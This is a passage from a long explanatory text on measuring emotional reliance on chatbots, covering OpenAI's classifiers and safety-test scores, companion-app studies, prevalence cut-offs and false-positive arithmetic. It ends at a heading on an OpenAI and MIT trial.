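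Phang and colleagues compared "power users" of Advanced Voice Mode with a control group, a random sample of people who used the same feature. Power users were those who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of Advanced Voice Mode messages on a particular day. The researchers added people to this list throughout the study and never removed anyone. No human read the conversations. The program stored only the labels and linked them to each user's account, which protected users' privacy but also meant that nobody could check a surprising label against the conversation.

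Power users triggered every classifier more often than controls, and some more than twice as often, including those for pet names, demands on the user, and the chatbot expressing a desire for something. All three describe ChatGPT's messages, and the label is the same whether the user asked to be called "honey" or the model started it.

The researchers then looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who had more than 80% of their conversations in English. Most of these users triggered most classifiers never or in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth for each classifier triggered it regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues conclude that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of emotional use, so an average across all users could hide them. However, they ranked users separately for each classifier, so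 the people who most often sought support were not necessarily the ones who most often expressed affection.

They also followed the users who had at least 14 days of activity, and fitted a straight line to each person's daily share of conversations that showed a sign. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a few sloped upwards. People joined the study on an exceptionally busy day, so some of the decline may just be a return to normal. The researchers could not tell whether the increases came from ChatGPT's behaviour or from something else, such as a bereavement or a divorce.

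The survey let the researchers check the classifiers against what people said about themselves. On ChatGPT's website, 4,076 people (1,743 power users and 2,333 controls) answered 11 questions in a pop-up. The two groups gave broadly similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say they would be upset if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of each group saw it as a friend. The survey appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so some of the people the researchers most wanted to study never saw the survey.

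Only about 400 people had both answered the survey and held enough conversations in English for the researchers to compare the two. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. They also had more conversations in which they expressed affection, sought support or treated the chatbot as human. This is encouraging, but the researchers report only average rates for each answer, without a correlation coefficient or an estimate of how many people who consider ChatGPT a friend the classifiers would miss. Someone can also consider ChatGPT a friend and still be able to give it up. The survey had a question about being upset at losing access, but none about failed attempts to cut down or neglected work.

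### Why long conversations can look more emotional

The rule that one "yes" is enough for a whole conversation creates a problem, because longer conversations offer more chances for a mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly answers "yes" for 0.5% of messages that do not show the sign. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a conversation of n messages is:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

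A person who never shows the sign would still appear to show it in about 5% of conversations that are 10 messages long, 22% of those with 50 messages, and 63% of those with 200. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so a method like this can make them look dependent even if they are not.

Two things reduce the effect in practice. Mistakes tend to cluster, since a classifier that misreads one of a user's jokes will probably misread the next, and clustered mistakes affect fewer conversations. The broad classifiers also stop most purely practical conversations from reaching the narrower ones, so the narrower ones usually wouldn't test Graham's 200 messages about code. But if he mentioned having had a miserable week, a broad classifier might fire, and then a narrower one would test all his messages.

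Phang and colleagues recognise the problem and propose a correction in an appendix. It replaces the question "Did any message trigger the classifier?" with "If we drew K messages at random from this conversation, how likely is it that at least one of them triggered the classifier?" K stands for the length of a standard conversation. If a conversation has N labelled messages and m of them got a "yes", the score is:

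1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. Conversations with fewer than K messages keep the old score of 0 or 1.

With K set at 10, a 200-message conversation scores 0.05 instead of 1 if one message is flagged, and about 0.66 if 20 are. If every flag is false and flags occur at the 0.5% rate, the average score for a 200-message conversation falls from 0.63 to about 0.05, the same as for a 10-message conversation. The correction therefore makes long and short conversations comparable, but it doesn't remove the effect of false flags on either.

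When the researchers applied the correction to conversations from the trial, the heaviest ChatGPT users scored lower than before relative to everyone else, but the overall pattern remained similar. Length alone therefore doesn't explain why heavier users triggered the classifiers more. For simplicity, the paper's main results still use the uncorrected scores. One of those results is that total time spent using ChatGPT predicts emotional engagement better than any other factor the researchers examined, which is the kind of result the bias would exaggerate.

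The calculation does not apply directly to the study of ordinary users, where the classifiers judged each whole conversation in a single query. A conversation of 200 messages therefore did not give them 200 separate chances to make a mistake. Length could still matter, because a longer conversation has more room for a genuine remark such as "You're a great friend", and one such remark counts as much as many.

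### Judging the user and judging the reply

OpenAI's later work on emotional reliance, published in October 2025, has a different purpose. The company wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the kinds of conversation it is worried about and how the model should and should not respond. Outside mental health experts reviewed the guides. OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" only for worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model, so its guide to emotional reliance is much narrower than EmoClassifiersV1. Helen's conversations shouldn't count as concerning under it.

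The guides support two kinds of measurement, which are easy to confuse. One flags the user's state, which OpenAI does to estimate how many people show signs of heightened attachment. The other grades the model's reply. In an example OpenAI published, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, explains that it is there to add to the good things people give them, not to replace those things, and asks what makes these conversations easier. A grader would approve of this reply, but the user still prefers AIs to people. Better grades show that the model is behaving more as OpenAI intends, but they don't measure whether any user has become less dependent.

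OpenAI's best-known figures are grades of its models' replies. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, an automated grader found that 97% of the updated GPT-5 model's replies complied with the guide, compared with 50% for the previous version. This means the share of bad replies fell by about 94%. OpenAI estimated that the share fell by about 80% in real conversations. Clinicians who compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, found 42% fewer undesirable replies. These results are compatible because they come from different conversations and the clinicians used a different model for comparison. But the largest improvement comes from a test in which OpenAI's automated grader judged replies against the company's own guide.

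The clinicians also disagreed with one another quite often. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies across emotional reliance, suicide and other serious mental health situations, and they agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI has not published a figure for how often clinicians agree that a particular user is emotionally reliant.

Agreement of 71% to 77% also overstates the clinicians' consistency, because two people who each approved of half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. Correcting for this would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If the clinicians approved of many more replies than they rejected, or the reverse, chance agreement would be higher and kappa lower. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair". A score of 97% therefore means that the model nearly always followed the written rules, but some clinicians would probably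 still object to some of those replies.

### The safety tests since October 2025

OpenAI publishes the results of such tests in system cards, which describe a model's safety testing. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the exact scores behind the 50% and 97%. A reply counts as acceptable if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence prohibit. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the earlier model's score of 0.507 does not mean that half of its everyday replies were harmful.

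Later cards have added newer models and a different kind of test:

| Model | October 2025 card | November 2025 card | May 2026 card (simulated conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.507 | 0.688 | – |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.976 | 0.986 | – |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | 0.945 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | – | – | 0.992 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | – | 0.995 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | – | 0.963 |

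The same August model scored 18 points higher in the second card than in the first. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change, and the jump shows why it makes sense to compare models only within a single card.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) also compares the prepared test with early measurements from real use. The prepared conversations are typically very long, and OpenAI makes them harder by including bad replies from past models in the earlier turns. A model can evidently get worse at the hardest cases while getting better at common ones. The score of GPT-5.1 Thinking, a version that takes longer to reason, fell slightly on the prepared test, from 0.812 to 0.785. In real use, however, it gave fewer undesirable replies than the model before it, an improvement in which OpenAI had high statistical confidence.

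The newer test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses a simulated user who responds to the model's replies, so each conversation can develop differently. The grader marks every reply from the model, not just the last. The share of acceptable replies fell from 0.995 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.963 for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI notes that the fall was not statistically significant and that it saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users.

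These scores are for single replies, and small differences add up over a long conversation. If bad replies occurred independently, about 10% of 20-reply conversations with the older model would contain at least one, compared with about 53% with the newer model. Bad replies probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real figures should be lower. Still, someone who talks to a chatbot every night will receive far more replies than a test of a single conversation covers.

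OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to test a new model on more typical conversations before its release. The company samples past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes the last reply from each, has the new model write a replacement, and labels the result automatically. For mental health, OpenAI used this method to predict that prohibited replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The conversations are realistic, but the new model writes only one reply in each, so the method cannot show whether a different answer would have led the user to log off or keep talking.

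OpenAI applies stricter rules on emotional reliance to users it believes are under 18, and trains its models not to engage in romantic roleplay with them or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six tests for this age group, including one on emotional reliance.

### Detectors for companion chatbots

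ChatGPT is mainly a general-purpose assistant, so OpenAI's results may not apply to products that people use mainly for companionship. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that Character.AI and Replika users had donated for research. They removed transcripts that consisted only of roleplay, because the feelings a user expresses in character may not be their own. This left 114 transcripts from 110 adults.

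The study used earlier research to compile a list of 14 behaviours related to "emotional overreliance", defined as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive or reduces a person's autonomy. It listed 35 harms separately to test whether the behaviours and harms occurred together. Three to five people labelled each transcript, and a label counted only if a majority supported it. Their agreement on the 14 behaviours was reasonable, with a median of 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was lowest, at 0.53, for compulsively returning to the chatbot.

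At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63%), but only 9.8% of users' messages contained any of them. Five transcripts accounted for 61% of the labelled messages. As in the ChatGPT study, most of the emotional material came from very few people.

The 63% needs careful reading, because two behaviours, sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, made up 62% of all the labels. Both resemble items on the LLM-D12's relationship scale. One user received the companion label for asking the chatbot for a story about its "life as a spy" and offering to listen to its experiences, which may have been playful. The behaviours that best fit the researchers' definition of overreliance were rare. Claims that only the chatbot could meet the user's needs and statements about not needing to talk to other people each appeared in five transcripts,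 and compulsive return appeared once. The researchers agree that no single behaviour shows a problem, and recommend looking for combinations that recur.

They found signs of harm in 12 transcripts, or 10.5%. Harms often occurred together with the 14 behaviours, partly because the list of behaviours includes "emotional dependence" and the list of harms includes "dependency". Emotional dependence occurred together with a harm 25 times, and in 11 of those the harm was dependency. Someone who keeps turning to the chatbot for comfort could receive both labels for much the same thing.

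One of the 12 cases also shows a limit of grading replies. A woman had been telling her chatbot about her family problems, and it encouraged her to see a therapist, which many safety guides would approve of. But she could not afford a therapist, and being reminded of that left her more upset.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three openly available language models could find the 14 behaviours automatically. They ran the models on their own computers to avoid sending intimate conversations to an outside company. They gave each model up to five messages before and after the one it was classifying. They measured success mainly by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall, and set 0.70 as satisfactory for finding the behaviour itself.

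At least one combination of model and prompt met the standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. The models detected claims of exclusivity very well, with an F1 of 0.96, but only just met the standard for treating the chatbot as a genuine companion. They found no cases of compulsive return or of not needing other people. The high scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of many combinations for each behaviour and reported its score on the same data. Feeling less alone had an F1 of 1.00, but there were only seven examples of it, from four transcripts.

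The test conditions also made the task much easier than real monitoring would be. In every test, one message in five showed the behaviour, but in the full transcripts, claims of exclusivity appeared only 16 times in 12,726 user messages. If a detector found 90% of such claims and wrongly flagged 2% of other messages, about 92% of its flags in the test would be right. In the full transcripts, it would find about 14 of the 16 claims and wrongly flag about 254 other messages, so only about 5% of its flags would be right. Half of the other messages in the test were deliberately confusing, so a detector might make fewer mistakes on ordinary conversation, but it would have to make far fewer to be useful. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating their scores as estimates of precision in real use.

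*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu et al., 2026) labels user and chatbot messages separately, using about 47,000 messages from conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. Each user message gets one of five labels, such as distress or asking for help, and each reply gets one of seven, such as advice, a follow-up question or emotional validation. Together, the labels show how a chatbot tends to respond to a particular kind of vulnerability. For example, GPT-4.1 mostly gave advice, while Replika asked questions and offered warmth. Over four weeks of weekly conversations with 110 people, GPT-4.1 gradually asked fewer questions of those in distress.

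Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the labelling. Overall, it agreed with two of the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other. That overall score hides a much worse result in the category that matters most for safety, in which the chatbot sets a boundary, disagrees with the user, or refers them to other help. The model found only 29% to 34% of the replies that the researchers had put in this category, though most of the replies it did put there belonged. Anyone who used it to measure how often a chatbot challenges its users would therefore get about a third of the true rate.

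### Signs in the wording itself

The classifiers described so far depend on people saying something revealing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, looked instead for signs of personality in ordinary wording. They surveyed 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 to measure attachment anxiety (which includes worrying about abandonment and needing reassurance) and attachment avoidance (discomfort with closeness) in their close relationships. Participants also shared their ChatGPT histories. After the researchers removed transcripts that were too short or not mainly in English, 105 remained.

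The analysis used a program that counts words in categories such as emotion and self-reference. To avoid counting homework and code that people had pasted in, the researchers kept only messages of fewer than 20 words, which left 19,930. They averaged the results for each person, so someone who wrote thousands of messages counted no more than anyone else.

People with more attachment anxiety used more emotional words (a correlation of 0.31), more words such as "I" and "me" (0.28), and more language about the future (0.28). Attachment avoidance was not reliably linked to wording. The differences appeared even though most of the messages were practical. The researchers read 100 messages from highly anxious users and classed 59 as technical or homework help and only 13 as self-expression, including "Can you please love me?"

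A correlation of 0.31 means that attachment anxiety accounts for about 10% of the variation between people in their use of emotional words. This is far too little to identify an anxious individual, though it is enough to find a pattern in a group. The 20-word limit probably removed some of the most revealing messages, since people tend to write at length when they confide their troubles. The questionnaire was about romantic partners, so the study did not measure attachment to ChatGPT.

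The survey suggests a connection between anxiety and emotional reliance. People who were more anxious felt better understood by ChatGPT and more relieved after discussing personal matters with it. They were not significantly more worried about relying on it too heavily, but the survey asked only about relying on it for tasks. Wang and colleagues are concerned that companies could use such traces to profile vulnerable people without their knowledge. Any system that monitors intimate conversations for signs of dependence carries a similar risk, because the same information could help a company protect users or keep them talking.

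### What conversations leave out

Colin might never mention in his chats that he has deleted the app twice or that he turns down invitations, and almost none of his other trouble need appear there either. He could spend two hours a night cheerfully discussing films, and a classifier would find less to flag than in Helen's conversations about her loneliness. The times of his messages would show how late he stays up, but not that he had meant to stop at half past twelve. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their method will miss people who return compulsively or quietly replace human company with a chatbot. They suggest combining transcripts with records of use over time and with users' own reports.

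Classifiers can also miss distress about a chatbot being unavailable. Colin could not write to his chatbot about how unsettled he felt on the evening it was down, so a classifier could detect his distress only if he mentioned it after the service came back. People who are ashamed of how much they use a chatbot may never mention such distress, and someone who gives up and leaves in despair produces no more text to classify.

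Each company also sees only the conversations on its own product. If Helen used ChatGPT for recipes but relied emotionally on a companion app, OpenAI's classifiers would detect no emotional reliance. If Colin deleted his app a third time and moved to a rival, the first company's records would look the same as if he had recovered.

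## Setting a cut-off and estimating how many people are affected

Published estimates of how many people have a problem with AI differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, classified 17.14% of a large group of Chinese adolescents as dependent on AI, and 24.19% when they surveyed the group again the next semester. Revesai (2025), in *Generative AI dependency*, found addictive patterns in 32.7% of 248 undergraduates at a university in Zimbabwe. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

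Estimates of how often people turn to chatbots for emotional support show a similar gap. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast a developer's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania with a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions. They suggest that such figures may reflect different definitions rather than competing measurements of the same thing. Definitions also explain much of the gap in estimates of dependence, but the samples, time periods and cut-offs differ too.

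### Why the estimates differ

Huang and colleagues' Chinese survey asked about AI in general, defined to include chatbots, service robots and voice assistants such as Siri. Its five items came from smartphone addiction scales. OpenAI looked only for worrying attachment to ChatGPT itself. A student who can't stop using ChatGPT for homework could therefore be a case in the Chinese survey but should not be one in OpenAI's count.

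It is also unclear which technology the Chinese students had in mind. The paper dates both surveys to 2022, with the first in the spring, months before ChatGPT's release. But the definition of AI that the students read mentions ChatGPT, so either the date or the wording is presumably a mistake.

The samples have little in common. The Chinese students were 13 years old on average, and Revesai studied a single university. OpenAI's figure covers everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week, including people who only asked for a recipe. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* put weekly users at 700 million, so even 0.15% is about a million people.

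A one-week period also gives a lower figure than a longer one would, because some people show signs only occasionally. Among a stable group of users, the figure for a whole year would still be 0.15% if the same people showed signs every week, but it would be 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if no one showed signs in more than one week. Even 7.8% is well below 17%, so the time period alone cannot explain the gap.

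Huang and colleagues counted students as dependent if their average answer was above a cut-off of 2, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). A student who mildly disagreed with four items and agreed with one would have an average of 2.2 and count as dependent. This helps explain why, in the first survey, more students counted as dependent than reported any one of the five problems, each of which was reported by between 9.35% and 15.73% of students.

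The lowest of those figures, 9.35%, is the share who said AI was jeopardising their studies and relationships. Any rule that required this answer would have counted at most 9.35% of students as dependent in the first survey and 14.08% in the second. This stricter cut-off would have almost halved the first estimate, but the result would still have been about 60 times OpenAI's.

Checking the other explanations would take new data. Researchers could give the same questionnaire to a random sample of ChatGPT users to see how much the choice of sample affects the estimate. To test the definitions, they would need to run OpenAI's classifier on the conversations of people who had also filled in the questionnaire. Only OpenAI can do this at scale or say how many of the people it flags in one week it would flag again in the next.

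### Ways to set a cut-off

One method is to require a fixed number of symptoms, as the proposed diagnosis of internet gaming disorder does by requiring five out of nine. Anyone can then see which problems a case has. But a researcher who applies this method to a chatbot questionnaire has to decide whether "agree" counts as a symptom or only "strongly agree" does. The threshold of five was also chosen for gaming, and nobody has shown that it suits chatbots.

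Vasiliu proposes a provisional framework with four features: loss of control, functional impairment, emotional reliance, and continued use despite awareness of the consequences. Colin, who keeps reinstalling his app, has all four. Helen, who talks to her chatbot because she is lonely, has only emotional reliance. The framework requires "several" features, which would include Colin and exclude Helen, but it doesn't give a number, so many cases in between are unclear.

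Another method is to use the midpoint of the scale as the cut-off. This is simple, but the midpoint has no clinical meaning. If researchers worded the items more mildly, more people would score above it without any change in their behaviour. Huang and colleagues used a cut-off below the midpoint, which is 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4.

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China*, surveyed 241 students, focusing on frequent users of AI. Scores could range from 16 to 80, and the researchers counted 40 or more as a sign of risk. By this rule, 37.76% of the students were at risk, with 29.46% at mild risk, 8.30% at moderate risk and none at severe risk.

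To support the cut-off, the researchers used k-means clustering to divide the students into two groups by score. The groups averaged 31.83 and 52.64, and the midpoint, 42.24, was close to the cut-off of 40. But k-means will produce two groups whenever it is set to, even when the scores have no natural division. If the scores followed a symmetrical bell curve, it would draw the line at the average and put half the students in the higher group.

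The small difference between 40 and 42.24 also matters more than it seems. The overall average was 38.05, which must be a weighted average of the two group averages. The share of students in the higher group is therefore:

(38.05 − 31.83) / (52.64 − 31.83) ≈ 0.30

About 72 students met the statistical cut-off, compared with the 91 who scored 40 or more. Hu and colleagues report that the two cut-offs did not produce significantly different classifications, but using the statistical one would have lowered their estimate from 38% to 30%.

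Students who scored above 40 reported more harm to their work, social life, health, hobbies and mood. This is good evidence that the scores are related to harm, but it doesn't show that 40 is the right cut-off. If harm tends to rise with the score, students above almost any cut-off would report more of it. The researchers' definition of AI addiction requires marked impairment, but they measured the effects on students' lives in a separate part of the questionnaire and did not use those answers to decide who was at risk. They describe their cut-offs as exploratory and not diagnostic.

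A cut-off can also make improvement look larger than it is. Thirty of the at-risk students completed a six-month exercise programme, and 25 of them scored below 40 afterwards, but a fall from 41 to 39 is enough to move someone into the "normal" range. People selected for high scores also tend to score lower the next time even without treatment. The average fell by more than 14 points, which is probably too much for this tendency alone to explain, but without a comparison group the study cannot show how much the exercise contributed.

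Latent profile analysis, a more elaborate method, groups people who have similar patterns of answers across several measures. The researcher still has to choose how many groups to keep, as *Latent profiles of problematic internet use and their associations with physical activity* shows with data on college students' internet use. The smallest group contained 37% of the students when there were two groups, 19% with three, 9% with four and 5% with five. The statistical fit kept improving up to five groups, but the researchers chose four because the fifth mostly subdivided an existing group by severity. Someone who counted the smallest group as the problematic users could have reported a prevalence between 5% and 37%, depending on the number of groups.

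The choice of measures also matters. *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students* defined its profiles by loss of control, compulsive use and academic avoidance. These are reasonable signs of problematic use, but the resulting groups would be a poor basis for estimating how many people rely emotionally on AI.

The best way to set a cut-off is to compare scores with clinical interviews, which the validation studies did not do. Suppose clinicians judge that 40 of 400 chatbot users have lost control of their use and suffer real impairment. A cut-off of 25 might correctly flag 36 of the 40 and wrongly flag 72 of the other 360, for a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Raising the cut-off to 32 might reduce the correct flags to 26 and the wrong ones to 11, for a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 97%. Researchers could then choose a cut-off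 based on these error rates and test it on a new group of people.

Researchers have not tested a cut-off in this way for any of the main chatbot scales, so none has one that is defensible for diagnosis or for estimating prevalence. Hu and colleagues at least explain how they set theirs. Isbulan and colleagues expect their scale to be useful for screening students, but they compare average scores between groups instead of reporting a number of cases. This is more cautious because averages do not require a cut-off.

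Until better evidence exists, researchers can at least report their results under several cut-offs. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of American adults, checked whether its results held under several definitions of heavy chatbot use for mental health. It did so because its main definition included anyone who used chatbots every day, even for less than ten minutes, but excluded someone who used them for three hours on each of two days a week.

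### The same answers under two rules

In an invented example, twenty students answer five items like those in the Chinese survey, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Under the first rule, a student counts as a case if their average is above 2, which means a total of at least 11. Under the second, a student must agree both that AI is harming their studies or relationships and that they have tried and failed to cut down.

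| Number of students | Feels dependent | Uses it too much | Harm | Upset without it | Failed to cut down | Total | Case under rule 1 | Case under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | No | No |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | No | No |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 | No | Yes |

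From the same answers, the first rule gives a prevalence of 20% and the second gives 10%. Only one student is a case under both. The second rule drops some of the first rule's cases but also adds the student in the last row, who has failed to cut down and is suffering harm but scores too low for the first rule.

### False alarms when cases are rare

OpenAI's estimate comes from a classifier, so false alarms are a concern here too, as they are in testing for a rare disease. Suppose 0.15% of a million users really do have heightened attachment. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would give these results:

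| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened attachment | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| No heightened attachment | 998,500 | 9,985 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,335 |

Only about 12% of the flags would be correct. Counting every flag as a case would give a prevalence of 1.13%, more than seven times the true figure.

If we know the classifier's error rates, we can correct for this. The share of users flagged consists of true cases that the classifier catches and non-cases that it wrongly flags:

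share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001335 / 0.89 = 0.0015, the true figure of 0.15%. The correction recovers the number of cases but doesn't identify which of the 11,335 flagged users are true cases.

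The correction also requires a very precise estimate of specificity. Assuming a specificity of 98.9% instead of 99% would give a corrected prevalence of 0.04%, while assuming 99.1% would give 0.26%. To measure a specificity of about 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, researchers would need correct labels for roughly 38,000 people without the condition.

OpenAI's announcement does not give its classifier's precision or recall, or say whether the 0.15% includes a correction. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially, and that finding a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false positives. If 0.15% is the share of users flagged, the true prevalence is 0.15% × precision / recall. That would be about 0.04% with 20% precision and 80% recall, or 0.6% with 80% precision and 20% recall. To reach the 17.14% of the first Chinese survey, the classifier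 would have to miss more than 99% of cases, so its errors are unlikely to explain the gap unless the two studies also counted different things.

The same arithmetic applies to questionnaires, which probably make more mistakes than a classifier built to find rare cases. A questionnaire with a specificity of 85% would flag 15% of people in a group with no cases. If its sensitivity were 90% and it flagged 17.14% of people, the true prevalence would be about 3%. Nobody knows the Chinese scale's error rates, but when an unvalidated questionnaire flags a high percentage of people, most of them could be false positives.

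### Complaints on Reddit and messages to ChatGPT

There is another large gap between what people post about ChatGPT and what they type into it. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, from December 2022 to November 2025. A program identified recurring topics, then a language model labelled each post three times, and the majority result decided each label.

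Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about companionship both began to rise around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Only 364 posts were about both, out of 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about companionship. Together, the two groups made up about 3.5% of all posts. Of the posts about therapy alone, 20% described a positive effect on the person's life, so not all the posts were reports of trouble.

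The share was much higher among complaints about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 while withdrawing GPT-4o. Between 7 and 14 August, 1,332 posts expressed frustration with a version of the product, objected to losing GPT-4o, or complained of lost conversations. Dai and colleagues found emotional engagement in 406 of them, or 30.5%. They contrast this with *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which found that only 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT concern relationships and personal reflection. (Dai and colleagues give this figure as 1.8% in one place.) United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* notes that another 0.4% involve games or roleplay.

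One percentage is a share of complaints on a public forum during a single unusual week, and the other is a share of everything people type into ChatGPT. Someone who has just lost a favourite companion has more reason to post than someone who asked for a recipe. If 1.9% of users were emotionally engaged and were about 23 times as likely as other users to post a complaint, they would account for 30.5% of complaints, so both figures can be accurate. The forum's users are also unrepresentative, since Reddit users tend to be younger, more educated and more often male than the general population.

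The numerator of the 30.5% is also fairly broad. Only 164 of the 406 posts had the therapy or companionship label. The other 242 came from a further search of the complaints and included posts that criticised the emotional limits placed on models and posts that expressed grief. A person could object to those limits without being attached to ChatGPT. Counting only the labelled posts would lower the figure to 12.3% of complaints. The full 406 made up 8.3% of all posts that week.

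Dai and colleagues treat the gap as evidence of how much emotional engagement matters, or at least seems to matter, to the people involved. This is reasonable, because a rare use can be very important to someone. But neither figure estimates emotional dependence. The 1.9% includes a message about a quarrel with a friend even if the writer only wants advice, and excludes an attached user's request for a dinner recipe.

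Forum posts are more useful for noticing a change early than for estimating prevalence. Dai and colleagues built a monitoring system that tests whether a topic is becoming more common, and showed that it could have raised an alert about therapy posts by 29 October 2024. The result depended on how well the system could recognise the topic. An earlier version of its therapy category, based only on posts from the first 16 weeks, never raised an alert.

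### Choosing a cut-off for a purpose

At the error rates in the million-user example, each correct flag comes with about seven false ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged.

If the chatbot only offers a link to support or suggests a break, a needless offer costs little, while missing someone like Colin could cost a lot. A simple rule is to make the offer when the probability of a real problem is higher than:

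cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If missing a case is 19 times as bad as making a needless offer, the threshold is 5%, and flags that are right 12% of the time are good enough. Limiting a user's access is a much more serious step. Helen, for example, would lose evening conversations that help with her loneliness. If wrongly limiting access is as bad as missing a case, the threshold is 50%, and the same flags would be far too unreliable.

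Researchers who want to count cases can tolerate some wrong flags, because they can correct the total if they know the error rates well. When cases are rare, a cut-off with very high specificity is usually best, since even small uncertainties about the rate of false alarms can make the estimate unreliable. Overestimates could lead to needless treatment or regulation, while underestimates could leave people without services they need.

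Comparing two versions of a product also calls for high specificity. Suppose a new version doubled the true prevalence from 0.15% to 0.30%. With the same classifier, the share of users flagged would rise from 1.13% to 1.27%, an increase of 12%, so a developer could easily dismiss a serious change as a small one. The developer should also check that the classifier works equally well on both versions. If the new version's friendlier style led users to write more warmly, the classifier might wrongly flag more of them. A drop in specificity of 0.1 percentage points would raise the share flagged by almost as much as the doubling did.

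Training a model on flagged conversations requires particular care, because the model can repeat a mistake in millions of conversations. If a developer used them to teach a chatbot to encourage more human contact, and only 12% of the flags were correct, most of the training examples would come from people without heightened attachment. The chatbot might then urge Ruth, who enjoys her detective stories and sees plenty of her sister, to spend more time with real people.

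A stricter cut-off would help. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.99%, the classifier would flag about 1,000 of the million users, and 90% of the flags would be right. It would miss 600 cases, but a developer does not need every case to train a model. However, the model might learn how to respond to people who openly declare their attachment, but not to someone as reticent as Colin.

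## Testing by experiment whether chatbot use causes dependence or relief

Identifying people who rely heavily on a chatbot does not show how it affected them. Colin may sleep badly because he talks to his companion late into the night, or he may talk to it because he can't sleep. Helen goes to bed feeling less lonely than she did when she moved, but after eight months in a new town she might have felt better anyway. Experiments can separate such explanations by randomly assigning people to different chatbots.

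### What random assignment can and cannot settle

Suppose researchers recruit 400 people as lonely as Helen and toss a coin for each to decide who gets a companion chatbot for a month and who gets a word game. Both groups should start with about the same mix of shyness, bereavement, insomnia and other causes of loneliness, including those nobody thought to measure. If one group ends the month clearly less lonely, the most likely reason is what the researchers gave them.

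Heavy use is much harder to assign than light use. Researchers can ask volunteers to use a chatbot for ten minutes a day, but few would agree to two hours a night, and an ethics committee would have good reason to object. Problematic use is even harder to assign because it means failing to keep to one's own limits, and someone who opens a chatbot every day because a study requires it is only following instructions. Most trials therefore assign light use and let participants decide whether to do more.

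Averages can also hide rare harm. If 0.15% of users show heightened attachment, as OpenAI estimated for a given week, a trial of 1,000 people would include one or two such users. Even if a chatbot doubled that number, the average score on any questionnaire would hardly change. A trial that finds no average effect is therefore good evidence against a common harm, but not against a rare one such as the psychosis of the software developer who had talked to a chatbot for hours a day.

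### The OpenAI and MIT trial

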